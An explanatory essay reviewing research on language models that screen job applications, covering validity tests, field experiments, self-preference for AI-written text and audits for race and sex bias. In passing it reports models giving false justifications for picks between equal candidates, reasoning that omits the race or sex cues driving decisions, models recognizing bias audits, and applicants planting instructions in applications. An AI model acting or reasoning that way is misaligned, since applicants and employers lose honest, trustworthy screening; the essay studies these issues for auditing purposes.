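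Perhaps because of these difficulties, vendors have published little evidence. In a 2020 investigation cited by Castleman and colleagues, only one of 18 companies that sold algorithmic pre-employment assessments had published validation studies of its models.

The remaining option is to write candidate profiles so that one candidate is clearly better. Few people would dispute the right answer, but this works only for easy cases. Only recruiters' judgments and later performance can settle a real tradeoff, such as experience against skills.

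### Writing pairs with a known winner

Castleman and colleagues built their test in four steps, the first three of which are much like those Roy and colleagues used for their résumés:

1. A language model splits a job description into required and preferred qualifications.
2. It writes a base résumé that meets all the required qualifications and none of the preferred ones.
3. It makes weaker versions by removing *k* randomly chosen required qualifications, and stronger versions by adding *k* preferred ones, where *k* is 1, 2 or 3.
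4. For pairs of equals, it copies the base résumé, rewords it without changing the qualifications, and gives the two copies names or awards that suggest different races or sexes.

The tested model sees two résumés in random order. It can pick one or decline to choose, which counts as a tie. Criterion validity is the share of unequal pairs in which it picks the better candidate:

$$\text{criterion validity} = \frac{\text{unequal pairs in which the model picks the better candidate}}{\text{all unequal pairs}}$$

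Discriminant validity is the share of equal pairs in which it declares a tie:

$$\text{discriminant validity} = \frac{\text{equal pairs in which the model declares a tie}}{\text{all equal pairs}}$$

A tester needs both measures. A model that always declared a tie would have a discriminant validity of 1 and a criterion validity of 0, and a model that never declared one could have the reverse.

The researchers used 186 job descriptions, mostly for technology jobs, from the recruitment platform Greenhouse. They had both Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro write résumés, in case a model favored its own writing, and produced 2,361 unequal and 4,448 equal pairs. Because the procedure works with any job description, an employer can run it on its own new postings, which no model has seen in training.

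### How nine models did

The table shows criterion validity by the number of qualifications that differ, averaged over the résumés written by Claude and those written by Gemini. The last column shows discriminant validity for software engineering jobs.

| Model | One | Two | Three | Ties between equals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| GPT-5 | 0.87 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
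| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.78 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.37 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.75 |
| DeepSeek 3.1 | 0.70 | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.55 | 0.82 | 0.92 | 0.72 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.66 | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.18 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.47 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.96 |

Claude Sonnet 4 had the highest average score, 0.96, and scored slightly higher on Gemini's résumés than on its own. Most models did well when three qualifications differed, but none reached 0.95 when only one differed. Small differences are probably the most important case, since they are common among strong applicants for a competitive job. All nine models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may well do better.

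Criterion validity counts a tie as an error, the same as picking the weaker candidate, so it can make a model that often declares ties look worse than it is. The two Llama models have similar scores for software engineering, 0.74 for the small one and 0.72 for the large one. But the small model picked the weaker candidate in 14% of pairs, and the large one in only 2%. Most of the large model's other errors were ties. If the employer broke every tie with a coin toss, the better candidate would win 85% of the time with the large model and 80% with the small one. The large model's advantage would be greater if a recruiter settled the ties.

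For eight of the nine models, at least 84% of the errors were ties of this kind. The main risk with these eight is therefore that they miss a real difference between candidates. How much harm this does depends on how the employer handles ties.

#### Failing to declare a tie

When two candidates are equal, a model can make the opposite error and choose one anyway. A model that answered at random would declare a tie a third of the time. Llama 3.1 8B did so in only 18% of software engineering pairs and Gemma in 37%. Castleman and colleagues read some of the justifications and found that models sometimes described the candidates as equally qualified, then gave a false reason for choosing one, such as better formatting.

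Results also varied by job. GPT-5 declared a tie in 98% of equal pairs for software engineers, 84% for nurse practitioners, and only about two-thirds for wind turbine technicians. Some newer models seem better at this, judging by their sensible use of ties in Vohra and Ravikiran's study.

How readily a model declares a tie can also depend on the prompt. When the researchers reworded their prompt by hand, Gemma's criterion validity fell from 0.96 to 0.69 and its discriminant validity rose from 0.37 to 0.89. The main effect of the new wording was that Gemma declared ties more often. An employer therefore needs to measure both kinds of validity with the exact prompt it plans to use.

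#### Other jobs and real résumés

Criterion validity was 0.06 lower on average for nurse practitioners than for software engineers. Castleman and colleagues also took real résumés posted on Reddit, added any missing required qualifications, and then created stronger and weaker versions. Criterion validity was 0.09 lower on these than on the artificial résumés. Claude Sonnet 4's score fell only from 0.97 to 0.92, but Llama 3.3 70B's fell from 0.72 to 0.43. The models would therefore probably score lower on real applications than they do in the table.

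A simple keyword-matching program is a useful baseline, because a model that can't beat one on an employer's own jobs isn't worth paying for. In Chen and Xiao's test of small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B picked the stronger candidate more often than two such programs did, but Phi-3.5-mini beat only one of them.

### Some of the errors may be correct answers

Two of the examples in Castleman and colleagues' paper make me doubt that a perfect model would score 1. In one, the stronger résumé's summary has an extra sentence about the candidate's technical curiosity and passion for keeping up with industry trends. Six of nine models declared a tie, which counts as an error. But anyone can claim to be curious, and many recruiters would ignore the sentence too.

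In the other example, one candidate has a computer science degree from Harvard and the other lists no education. Seven of eight models returned a tie. This may be correct, because the requirement is a technical degree "or equivalent practical experience", and both candidates meet it if the second one's work history is good enough.

Disputable cases like these can't explain most of the errors. Only 92 of the comparisons that the researchers classified involved claims of soft skills, such as passion, and average criterion validity for those was 0.81, compared with 0.85 for educational credentials. Still, an employer that copies the method should first have a recruiter read the pairs and remove any in which the candidate meant to be better isn't clearly better. The researchers checked 80 pairs by hand and removed four with minor errors.

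### Real tradeoffs

In every unequal pair, the better candidate has everything the other has and something more, so the test can't show whether a model weighs qualifications sensibly.

Suppose a model adds up points for each qualification, as Gemini 2.0 Flash nearly did for the freelancers. If every qualification earns more than zero points, the candidate with the extra qualification gets the higher score, whether it is worth half a point or 50. The test can therefore catch a model that ignores or penalizes a qualification, but not one that gives it far too much weight. The model that treated Martin's certificate as equal to about ten years of experience would pass, because it correctly picks him when he has the certificate and as much experience as Helen.

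Pairs with such a clear winner may also be uncommon in practice. Suppose a job has ten relevant qualifications, and each applicant has a 50% chance of having each one, independently of the rest. The chance that one of two applicants has everything the other has and more is

$$2 \times \left( 0.75^{10} - 0.5^{10} \right) \approx 0.11$$

so in about 89% of pairs this standard gives no winner. Real qualifications tend to go together, which would make clear winners more common, but most close decisions would still involve a tradeoff.

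Castleman and colleagues argue that a model with valid pairwise choices can also rank a large pool, because its preferences can't form a circle. That follows only for pairs in which one candidate is better in every respect. A model could get all of those right and still make circular choices among the other pairs.

To test tradeoffs, an employer has to bring back human judgment. It could add perhaps 50 pairs in which each candidate is better at something, have three recruiters judge them separately, and keep the pairs on which all three agree. Comparing the model's choices with theirs would show whether its priorities resemble the employer's, but not whether the recruiters' priorities are right.

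### Agreement with employers' past decisions

*Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (Anzenberg, Samajpati and colleagues, 2025) used real applications in a larger test, comparing nine language models with Match Score, a specialized model trained on hiring data. All four authors work for Eightfold, which makes Match Score, so they had an interest in the result.

The researchers took about 10,000 candidate-job pairs from 2023 and 2024. A candidate counted as successful after reaching a stage such as an on-site interview, an offer or a hire. They removed personal details from the résumés, had every model score every pair, and calculated the area under the curve (AUC). This is the chance that a randomly chosen successful candidate gets a higher score than a randomly chosen unsuccessful one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

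Match Score had an AUC of 0.85. The language models scored between 0.74 and 0.77, with GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 the highest. These language models are now old and received only a general prompt.

Match Score probably leads partly because it was trained on employers' past decisions and then tested on predicting more of them. If the recruiters saw Match Score's ratings when they made those decisions, the test would favor it even more. The lead also nearly disappeared when the researchers used a single cutoff, selecting everyone at or above each model's median score. Match Score then had an F1 of 0.753, and GPT-4.1 had 0.749. F1 combines the share of selected candidates who were successful with the share of successful candidates who were selected.

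The language models clearly did better than guessing. But the comparison can't show whether they would have chosen better employees, because the recruiters' decisions counted as correct by definition.

### Field experiments

In a field experiment, researchers change a real hiring process for randomly chosen applicants and compare the results. The two recent field experiments with language models tested AI interviews rather than résumé screening, but they are the closest evidence on real outcomes.

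#### Recruiters with and without an AI report

*Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment* (Aka, Palikot and colleagues, 2025) describes experiments with micro1, a recruitment platform that employs two of the four authors. Its AI interviews candidates for 30 to 40 minutes and rates their skills. In the first experiment, 1,108 applicants for four technical jobs completed the interview. The researchers then randomly assigned each applicant either to recruiters who saw the AI's report along with the résumé or to recruiters who saw only the résumé and a keyword-based score. Hiring managers interviewed everyone the recruiters shortlisted, without knowing which group had chosen them.

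Of the candidates shortlisted with the report, 46% passed the manager's interview, compared with 29% of the others. The difference is 17.5 percentage points, but with only 140 finalists the standard error is 8.5, so the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 to 34 points. A second experiment, in which the AI interview was part of the normal application process for one job, found a difference of 20 points among 70 finalists, with a standard error of 11.8.

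These results are encouraging, but passing an interview is still a human judgment, and Aka and colleagues have no data on job performance. About 75% of the people invited to the AI interview never completed it, so the report may have helped in the second experiment partly because only more motivated applicants had one.

The study also found that résumés can overstate applicants' skills, so in any test based on résumés, a model can choose the better résumé but the worse candidate. In the second experiment, about 21% of the applicants who completed the interview had listed at least one required skill in which the AI found no proficiency. An independent developer who reviewed 60 of the interviews agreed with 96% of the AI's skill ratings.

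For junior jobs, conventional information about the candidate and the role predicted success in the final interview with an AUC of only 0.62. Adding the AI interview raised the AUC to 0.79. Better judgment alone probably can't make up for all the information missing from a junior applicant's résumé.

#### Offers and retention

A much larger experiment kept tracking applicants after they were hired. In *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel randomly assigned 70,000 applicants to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. According to ERE's *AI Outperformed Human Interviewers in a New Field Study* (2025), all the jobs were entry-level customer service positions in the Philippines. Human recruiters evaluated every interview and a standardized test, then decided whom to hire.

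*Voice AI in Firms* reports that AI interviews increased job offers by 12%, the number of people who started work by 18% and the number still there after 30 days by 17%. The last two figures are nearly the same, so people who started work were about as likely to stay with AI interviews as without them, and the gain in retention came almost entirely from hiring more people. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI recruitment systems, notes that the study found no significant difference in performance among the hires who had performance records.

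The AI interviews led to more hires, with no sign that the hires were worse. But people made all the decisions, so this result doesn't show that a model can choose well.

No field experiment seems to have tested whether a language model that ranks résumés picks people who later do better at work. Aka and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Cowgill in which an older kind of machine learning model screened résumés and improved selection compared with human reviewers, but that result may not hold for language models.

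#### Interviewing some of the rejected applicants

An employer can partly solve the selective labels problem by interviewing a random sample of the people its model rejects. The interviewers shouldn't know which candidates are from that sample, as in the experiments by Aka and colleagues.

Suppose the model rejects 400 applicants, and the employer interviews 20 of them at random. If three pass, the best estimate is that 15% of the rejected applicants, or 60 people, would have passed. Because the sample is so small, the true number could plausibly be anywhere from about 13 to 150, but even 13 would mean that the model is rejecting suitable people. The employer should then compare the 15% with the pass rate among applicants the model selected, since similar rates would mean that the model is adding little.

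### Favoring its own writing

Many applicants now use a language model to write their applications, and the employer's model may give higher ratings to text that it generated itself, which is called self-preference.

Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, tested this with 2,245 real résumés written before language models were widely used. They had several models write a new opening summary based on the rest of each résumé. Each model then compared two summaries for the same person, one written by a human and one it had written itself, and chose the stronger one.

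Xu and colleagues found a self-preference of 67% to 82% in the larger models after adjusting for features of the text such as length, tone and word choice. These figures are the probability that a model chooses its own summary minus the probability that it chooses the human-written one. GPT-4o's 82% means it would choose its own about 91% of the time and the human one about 9%. The models tended to choose their own summaries even when human annotators preferred the human-written ones.

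To estimate the effect on applicants, the researchers simulated shortlisting in 24 occupations. In each run, a model picked four finalists from ten résumés. These were five people's résumés in two versions, one with a summary written by a human and one with a summary written by the model. Applicants who used the same model as the evaluator were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than those with human-written summaries, depending on the occupation. The gap was largest in business fields such as sales and accounting.

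If 60% is a ratio, the model's own summaries would take about 2.5 of the four places on average, instead of two. But Xu and colleagues also write "more likely" when they mean a gap in percentage points, so the imbalance may be larger. Each person competed against a near copy of themselves, so the summaries differed in little but the writing. Real applicants differ in much more, so the effect on them is probably smaller.

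#### Is it really self-preference?

Comparing a model's text with human writing can't show whether the model prefers its own text or AI writing in general. When Xu and colleagues had models compare their own summaries with another model's, the preference for their own was much weaker and more mixed. After the same adjustment for text features, DeepSeek-V3 favored its own summaries by 12 to 15.5 points, but GPT-4o preferred DeepSeek's summaries to its own.

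In a broader reply that doesn't cover hiring, *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) argue that a model may choose its own bad answer simply because it can't judge the question well. They therefore checked how often the same model chose an equally bad answer by a different model. With this comparison, only about half of the earlier findings they re-examined were still statistically significant.

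A similar check in hiring would be to have GPT-4o choose between the human summaries and DeepSeek's. If it chose DeepSeek's about as often as it had chosen its own, it would be favoring AI writing in general. Applicants who write their own summaries would be at a disadvantage either way, but those who use AI would then gain no extra advantage from using the same model as the employer.

#### A follow-up with newer models

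Pagan, Ebling and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test in *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models*. Eleven models wrote cover letters for 50 candidates in each of ten jobs, and nine of the eleven scored the applications from 1 to 10. An AI wrote every letter, so any preference had to be for one model's writing over another's.

Self-preference was small when the models could see both the CV and the letter. DeepSeek V4 Flash favored its own letters the most, by 0.22 points, while Claude Haiku 4.5 showed essentially no preference. By comparison, well-matched candidates scored 2.25 points higher than moderately matched ones on the CV alone. The general preference for certain writers also shrank when the models could see the CV, with the most popular writer's advantage falling from 0.45 points to 0.12.

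Even small preferences can change who makes the shortlist. In the worst combination, all 25 stronger candidates used a small Llama model and all 25 weaker ones used DeepSeek V3.2. On average, about 1.8 of the stronger candidates lost their places because of the difference in writers. This case is extreme, since both groups would really use a mix of tools. Even when everyone used the same writer, about two of the 25 stronger candidates lost their places.

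Pagan and colleagues worry that this hurts poorer applicants, who may have only a small model that runs on their laptop. I find that less convincing, because anyone with internet access can use a much better chatbot for free. People who don't use AI at all may be at a larger disadvantage, but this study didn't measure that.

The preferences seem to come mostly from style. The models gave the most credit to letters that closely matched the wording and content of the job advertisement. Measurable features of the text explained almost as much of the remaining variation in scores as the writer's identity did. Applicants could therefore gain much of the same advantage by following the advertisement closely.

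#### Reducing the effect

Xu and colleagues tried two ways to reduce self-preference. Telling the model to ignore whether a human or an AI had written the text cut it from 79% to 30% for Llama 3.3 70B, but only from 82% to 61% for GPT-4o and from 72% to 60% for DeepSeek-V3. Having each model vote with two very small models brought self-preference below 31% for all three. I would be wary of the vote, though, because the two small models can outvote the strong one and may be much worse at recognizing a good candidate.

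Giving the model the CV along with the letter is a more natural remedy, but it doesn't always work. DeepSeek V3.2's preferences between writers became stronger when it also saw the CV. Replacing the letter or summary with a form that asks for facts would remove most of the prose the model could favor. Applicants can also sway a model by putting instructions to it in their applications. Keeping their text separate from the employer's instructions reduces this risk.

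An employer can measure self-preference with about 30 past applications written before AI tools became common. The screening model and two other models each rewrite every application without changing the facts. The screening model then scores all four versions separately, which takes 120 calls. If the three AI versions outscore the original by a similar amount, the screening model favors AI prose in general. If all three outscore the original but its own version scores highest, it also favors its own writing.

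## Testing for unequal treatment by race and sex

When the tester swapped the names on Helen's and Martin's résumés, the model still picked Martin. Social scientists have run the same kind of test on employers at a much larger scale. In a correspondence audit, they send out matched applications that differ only in a cue such as the name, and count how many of each get a reply. A consistent difference in replies must therefore come from the cue. But a name can suggest a person's income, education or citizenship as well as their race.

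### How employers treat matched applicants

The best baseline for American employers comes from *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (Kline, Rose and Walters, 2022). The researchers sent more than 83,000 fictitious applications to entry-level jobs at 108 of the country's largest companies. Each job received four pairs of applications, and each pair had one distinctively Black name and one distinctively White name. Employers contacted 24% of the applicants within 30 days. A Black name lowered the chance of contact by 2.1 percentage points.

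The 20% of companies that discriminated most accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost to discrimination. Men and women were equally likely to hear back on average, but some companies favored men and others favored women. A test that measures only the average gap can therefore miss a good deal of unequal treatment.

Someone who applies to one of the most discriminatory employers can also apply elsewhere, but that helps less if many employers use the same biased model.

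### The same audit on 14 models

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, copied this design but replaced the employer with a language model. They used 6,006 real American job postings and wrote four pairs of profiles for each, or 24,024 pairs in all. The two profiles in a pair had the same education, work history, age and sex. Each model saw one profile at a time and answered yes or no to whether the candidate should get a phone screen.

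GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 2023, favored White names by 2.12 points, almost exactly the gap Kline and colleagues found among employers. Gao and colleagues compare the model's gap with a lower human gap of 1.6 points, which they describe as adjusted for employer and occupation.

Of the 13 later models, nine significantly favored Black names, by 0.37 to 3.01 points, and four showed no significant gap. The largest gap came from Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024. The researchers also tested 13 of the models for gaps between men and women, using 48,048 pairs per model. The table shows the gaps in percentage points for six of these models. A positive number means the model favored White names or men.

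| Model | White minus Black names | Men minus women |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | Not significant | −5.80 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| Gemma 4 31B | −0.67 | −0.18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −0.37 | −0.03 (not significant) |
| GPT-5.4 mini | −0.14 (not significant) | +0.11 (not significant) |

Gao and colleagues conclude that bias reversed direction between generations of models. They suggest that the change was caused by post-training, in which developers shape a model's behavior after it has learned to predict text. In *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities*, Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2025) also found that models slightly favored women and non-White candidates, and suggest the same cause.

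That is plausible, but the evidence for a reversal is limited because GPT-3.5 Turbo is the only model from before 2024. Another large study, described below, found that GPT-3.5 Turbo favored women, so which sex a model favors seems to depend on the test as well as the model.

### Working out whether a gap is real

In most of Gao and colleagues' pairs, the model gave both candidates the same answer. These pairs reveal no preference, so the test uses only the discordant pairs, in which the model accepted one application and rejected the other. GPT-3.5 Turbo produced 1,396 of them. The candidate with the White name won 953 and the candidate with the Black name won 443, so the gap is

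$$\frac{953 - 443}{24{,}024} = 2.12\%$$

If names made no difference, the discordant pairs should split about evenly. McNemar's test measures how far they are from an even split:

$$\chi^2 = \frac{(|953 - 443| - 1)^2}{953 + 443} = \frac{509^2}{1{,}396} \approx 186$$

When there is no real difference, chance alone produces a value above 3.84 only about 5% of the time, so a value of 186 leaves no serious doubt that the difference is real.

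The discordant pairs are worth reporting as well as the gap. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, 5.8% of decisions changed with the name, and nearly a third of those changes favored the Black name. Some of the changes may be reactions to particular names. Others may be variation between runs, because Gao and colleagues relied on temperature zero to make each answer repeatable, which it doesn't guarantee. Random variation adds about equally to the changes in each direction, so it makes a gap harder to detect but doesn't create one.

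#### How many pairs an audit needs

The number of pairs depends on the size of the gap the tester wants to be able to detect and on how often pairs are discordant. If $d$ is the gap and $p$ is the share of discordant pairs, the number of pairs is

$$n = \frac{\left( 1.96\sqrt{p} + 0.84\sqrt{p - d^2} \right)^2}{d^2}$$

The 1.96 sets the usual 5% significance level. The 0.84 gives the test 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real gap. For a gap of 1 percentage point ($d$ = 0.01) and 6% discordant pairs ($p$ = 0.06), the test needs about 4,700 pairs. About 282 of them would be discordant, split roughly 165 to 118.

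| Discordant pairs | Gap of 0.5 points | Gap of 1 point | Gap of 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 6,300 | 1,600 | 400 |
| 6% | 18,800 | 4,700 | 1,200 |
| 15% | 47,100 | 11,800 | 2,900 |

The models Gao and colleagues tested cover this range, from 2.3% discordant pairs for Gemma 4 31B to 15.2% for Llama 3.1 8B. A tester can first run a few hundred pairs to estimate the rate for the employer's own tool.

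Small audits are close to useless for detecting gaps of this size. If 6% of 100 pairs are discordant, only six pairs are informative. Even a five-to-one split among them gives a McNemar statistic of 1.5, which is not statistically significant, so an apparent gap of 4 points would count as no evidence of bias. A vendor that reports no significant difference should therefore say how large a difference its test could have detected.

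Two other mistakes are common. One is to treat pairs as independent when they come from the same job posting or the same base résumé. Gao and colleagues avoided this by repeatedly resampling whole postings to calculate their margins of error. The other is to run many comparisons and report only the significant ones. With 36 comparisons and no real differences, about two would be significant at the 5% level by chance. When Gao and colleagues tightened the threshold to account for testing 14 models, the results for Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast were no longer significant.

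If the tool gives scores, the tester should compare those too. Every pair then provides some information, because two scores can differ even when both fall on the same side of a cutoff.

### The selection-rate ratio

American regulators commonly use a different measure, the selection-rate ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the highest rate of any group. Under the four-fifths rule, a ratio below 0.80 counts as initial evidence of adverse impact. As Kitahara and Yamaguchi (2026) explain in *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, the employer then has to show that its selection method relates to the job.

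For example, if an employer shortlists 30% of White applicants and 21% of Black applicants, the ratio is 0.70 and the employer fails.

The rule can miss real discrimination. The 2.1-point gap that Kline and colleagues found was 9% of the contact rate for Black names. This implies contact rates of about 23% and 25%, so the ratio is 0.92 and passes easily. In an earlier audit by Bertrand and Mullainathan, which Gao and colleagues describe, the gap was about 3.2 points, but employers called back only about 6.5% of applicants with Black names. The ratio there is about 0.67, which clearly fails. Much of the difference between the two ratios comes from how selective the employers were.

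A lenient first screen can therefore pass easily. If a tool advances 90% of one group and 75% of another, the ratio is 0.83, even though the tool rejects the second group two and a half times as often. Small differences also compound over several stages. Three stages, each with a ratio of 0.92, give an overall ratio of 0.78.

The ratio and the audit also measure different things. Employers usually calculate the ratio from real applicants, whose qualifications differ. A model could treat matched résumés identically and still fail the rule because it penalizes career gaps, which may be more common in one group. A correspondence audit would miss this problem, and the ratio alone can't show what caused it, so an employer needs both measures.

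### Why the audits disagree

Results conflict partly because studies tested different types of model. *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* (Wilson and Caliskan, 2024) found that résumés with White or male names did better in up to 85.1% of cases. It tested embedding models, which turn a résumé and a job description into numbers so that software can measure how similar they are. This is quite different from a chatbot reading a résumé and answering a question.

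Audits of chatbots also differ from one another in the cue for race or sex, the job, the form of the answer and the wording of the prompt. An audit of one job could easily miss bias that appears in other industries. *JobFair* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) found that seven of ten models were biased against men in at least one industry, most of all in healthcare.

#### An audit with disguised comparisons

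Vohra and Ravikiran made the most careful attempt to separate these explanations, sending 40,726 requests to five recent models. They tested whether a pattern found in a study of charitable aid also occurs in hiring. In that study, models favored minority applicants when rating them one at a time but penalized some groups when ranking them side by side. The same pattern in hiring could explain why audits contradict one another.

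The researchers used 12 applications each for hiring, lending and medical triage, and submitted each one under 40 different names. The models rated applicants, made yes-or-no decisions and ranked lists of four. In some lists, all four candidates had the same application under different names. In others, the applications differed in quality so that no single list looked like a test. Across many of these disguised lists, each racial group appeared equally often at every quality level and in every position, so the researchers could measure the effect of race.

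The researchers did not find the reversal. They had planned 36 tests, covering three fields, three forms of answer and four demographic comparisons, and none remained significant after correcting for the number of tests. In hiring decisions, the gap in shortlisting rates between Black and White names was about 0.2 percentage points, and the 95% interval excluded gaps of more than 0.5 points in either direction.

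A study that finds no disparity may be too weak to detect one, and Vohra and Ravikiran checked for this in two ways. They added artificial disparities to the medical triage rankings and measured a disparity of 0.50 standard deviations as 0.48, though they couldn't reliably detect the smallest ones. They also decided in advance what size of effect they wanted to rule out. They could rule out a ranking penalty as large as the biggest one in the charity study for hiring, but not for lending or triage.

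These results are averages across five models, so one of the models could still be biased. Gao and colleagues tested one of the five, Qwen3.5-397B, and found that it favored Black names by 1.04 points. If the other four had no gap, the average would be about 0.2 points, which is within Vohra and Ravikiran's margin of error.

#### List position and a false alarm

In these rankings, being listed first gave candidates a small advantage of 0.094 standard deviations. The largest effect of any demographic group was 0.049, though the difference between the two figures is uncertain. If an audit always listed one group first, the effect of position could therefore look like favoritism toward that group.

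A side test of different prompt wordings also nearly misled the researchers, because the Black names in the sample happened to be on weaker applications. The new wording seemed to lower ratings for Black names by 0.32 points on the five-point scale, but the effect shrank to 0.01 points when the researchers compared the same applications. A tester who audits only a sample of the combinations should check that each group got the same applications.

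#### Models usually recognize an obvious audit

Four applications that differ only in the applicant's name are obviously a test. When Vohra and Ravikiran later showed the models these requests and asked what they were for, the models called them fairness or bias tests 89% of the time when answering in their own words and 100% of the time when choosing from a list of possible purposes.

The models always tied these candidates. They also tied candidates who differed only in a hobby or neighborhood, and called those lists fairness tests just as often, so the ties don't show that the models were hiding a preference because they knew someone was checking. Since identical applications should tie anyway, we can learn little from these ties about what a model would do with real applicants.

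The disguised lists are better evidence. Without prompting, the models described only 2% of them as fairness tests, and there was still no detectable racial gap in hiring. This makes it less likely that current models treat names equally only when they recognize a test. That might still happen with other cues or longer prompts, so employers should include disguised comparisons in their own audits.

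#### Forced choices can create a gap

Chen and Xiao show how much the form of the answer can matter. They wrote 20 base résumés for professional jobs in Sydney and added details suggesting an Anglo, First Nations, Chinese, Indian or Vietnamese background. When models had to choose a winner against an Anglo comparator, the selection-rate ratio was 0.39, far below the four-fifths threshold. If that ratio comes from head-to-head pairs, it means about 28 wins for every 72 losses.

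The gap disappeared once the models could declare a tie. Chen and Xiao attribute the apparent bias to position and to differences in content unrelated to ethnicity. In forced choices, for example, models chose a résumé with a neutral extra section more often than one with ethnic details in that section.

This is a good reason not to treat a forced choice as a measure of prejudice, but it doesn't make the 0.39 harmless. If an employer's tool forbids ties, applicants will lose places because of whatever breaks the tie, even if the model has no stable preference between groups. The employer should audit the tool with the answer format it uses in practice.

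### Where gaps remain

Vohra and Ravikiran used short prompts and only names as cues. Several studies that changed one of those conditions have found larger or different gaps. Most tested older models, so their numbers may not apply to current ones, but their designs show what a basic audit can miss.

#### Black men and Black women

An, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models*, had five models score about 361,000 fictitious résumés from 0 to 100. All five gave women higher scores, and most gave Black men lower scores than White men. The researchers' summary, VoxDev's *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (2025), gives these differences for GPT-3.5 Turbo, compared with White men who had the same qualifications:

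| Group | Difference in score |
|---|---|
| Black women | +0.379 |
| White women | +0.223 |
| Black men | −0.303 |

Black men scored 0.303 points lower than White men, but Black women scored 0.156 points higher than White women. An audit that compared only Black and White applicants, with equal numbers of men and women, would have found an average gap of only about 0.07 points. A tester should therefore report results for each combination of race and sex.

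Even a third of a point on a 100-point scale can matter at a cutoff. An and colleagues estimated that with a cutoff of 80, which about 35% of applicants reached, the bias would lower Black men's chance of advancing by 1.4 percentage points and raise Black women's by 1.7.

This study's results on sex conflict with those of Gao and colleagues, although both studies tested GPT-3.5 Turbo. An and colleagues asked the model for a score, and it scored women higher. Gao and colleagues asked it for a yes or no, and it accepted men more often. The studies also used different résumés, and it isn't clear which difference mattered.

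#### Realistic prompts

*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) is probably the strongest challenge to the reassuring results. Karvonen and Marks first used short prompts that told the model not to discriminate, and found almost no bias. They then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. In some tests they also told the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates.

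Interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points, always in favor of Black and female candidates. With Meta's company description in the prompt, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash favored Black candidates by 6 to 9 points, and the gap for Mistral Small, an open-weight model, rose from 2 points to 11. The gaps for the three commercial models stayed about the same when the researchers removed the careers page's phrases about welcoming people from all backgrounds, which had seemed a likely cause.

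The gaps were also hard to predict. Asking the models to reason before answering removed the racial gap in the Meta test, but the gap returned when the researchers added the instruction to be selective.

Reading the models' reasoning didn't reveal the unequal treatment. The researchers examined 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the candidate's race or sex, and none of the model's explanations mentioned race or sex.

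The résumés all came from information technology, and most of the prompts had no detailed job description, so these tests weren't fully realistic either. A full description might give the model a better basis for its decision. But Vohra and Ravikiran didn't test their newer models with this kind of company context, so their result doesn't show whether the problem has gone away. An employer can check by auditing its complete prompt, including any text about the company.

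The job advertisement is part of that context. Kitahara and Yamaguchi, who work for the recruitment company Recruit, found that six small open models rated women as a poorer match when advertisements used words such as "competitive" and "decisive". Phrases such as "seamless cultural fit" lowered the scores of non-White candidates. The study explicitly labelled candidates' sex and race, which real résumés seldom do, and further tests showed that these labels accounted for most of the effect. The main test for sex differences changed the job titles as well as the wording.

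#### Salary estimates

Bias can appear in salary estimates as well as in decisions about whom to interview. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues turned each of 2,484 résumés into 12 versions, covering two sexes and six racial or ethnic groups. Five models, most of them older, estimated a salary for each version.

Every model gave the male versions higher salaries on average, by 0.98% to 2.82% ($756 to $2,715 a year), whether its role was ordinary recruiter or senior expert. Differences by race varied much more between models.

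These versions also differed in wording. The female résumés used adjectives such as "empathetic" and phrases such as "people manager", while the male ones used "decisive" and "technical lead". The researchers therefore ran a second experiment, with 300 résumés and four models, that combined each identity with each style of wording. Male-style wording raised the estimate in all eight combinations of model and role. A male name, title and pronouns raised it significantly in only four of the eight, where they accounted for about a third to three-fifths of the total gap.

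The effect of wording is harder to judge than that of the name. A technical lead may earn more than a people manager, so a model that responds to this difference is not necessarily biased. But if men and women tend to describe the same work differently, women will still lose money.

Models often favor women for interviews but give them lower salary estimates. One possible reason is that a salary estimate is partly a prediction of what someone earns now, and women earn less on average. An employer that uses a model to choose interviewees and to estimate salaries has to audit both uses.

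#### Cues that remain without a name

Removing the name from a résumé doesn't remove every clue to a person's background. Chen and Xiao's résumés all listed the same language, English, and had no ethnic names. The models still identified the intended background 75.7% of the time from descriptions of community work, activities and interests. They were right every time when the clues were explicit, and between 8.6% and 69% of the time, depending on the model, when the clues were faintest.

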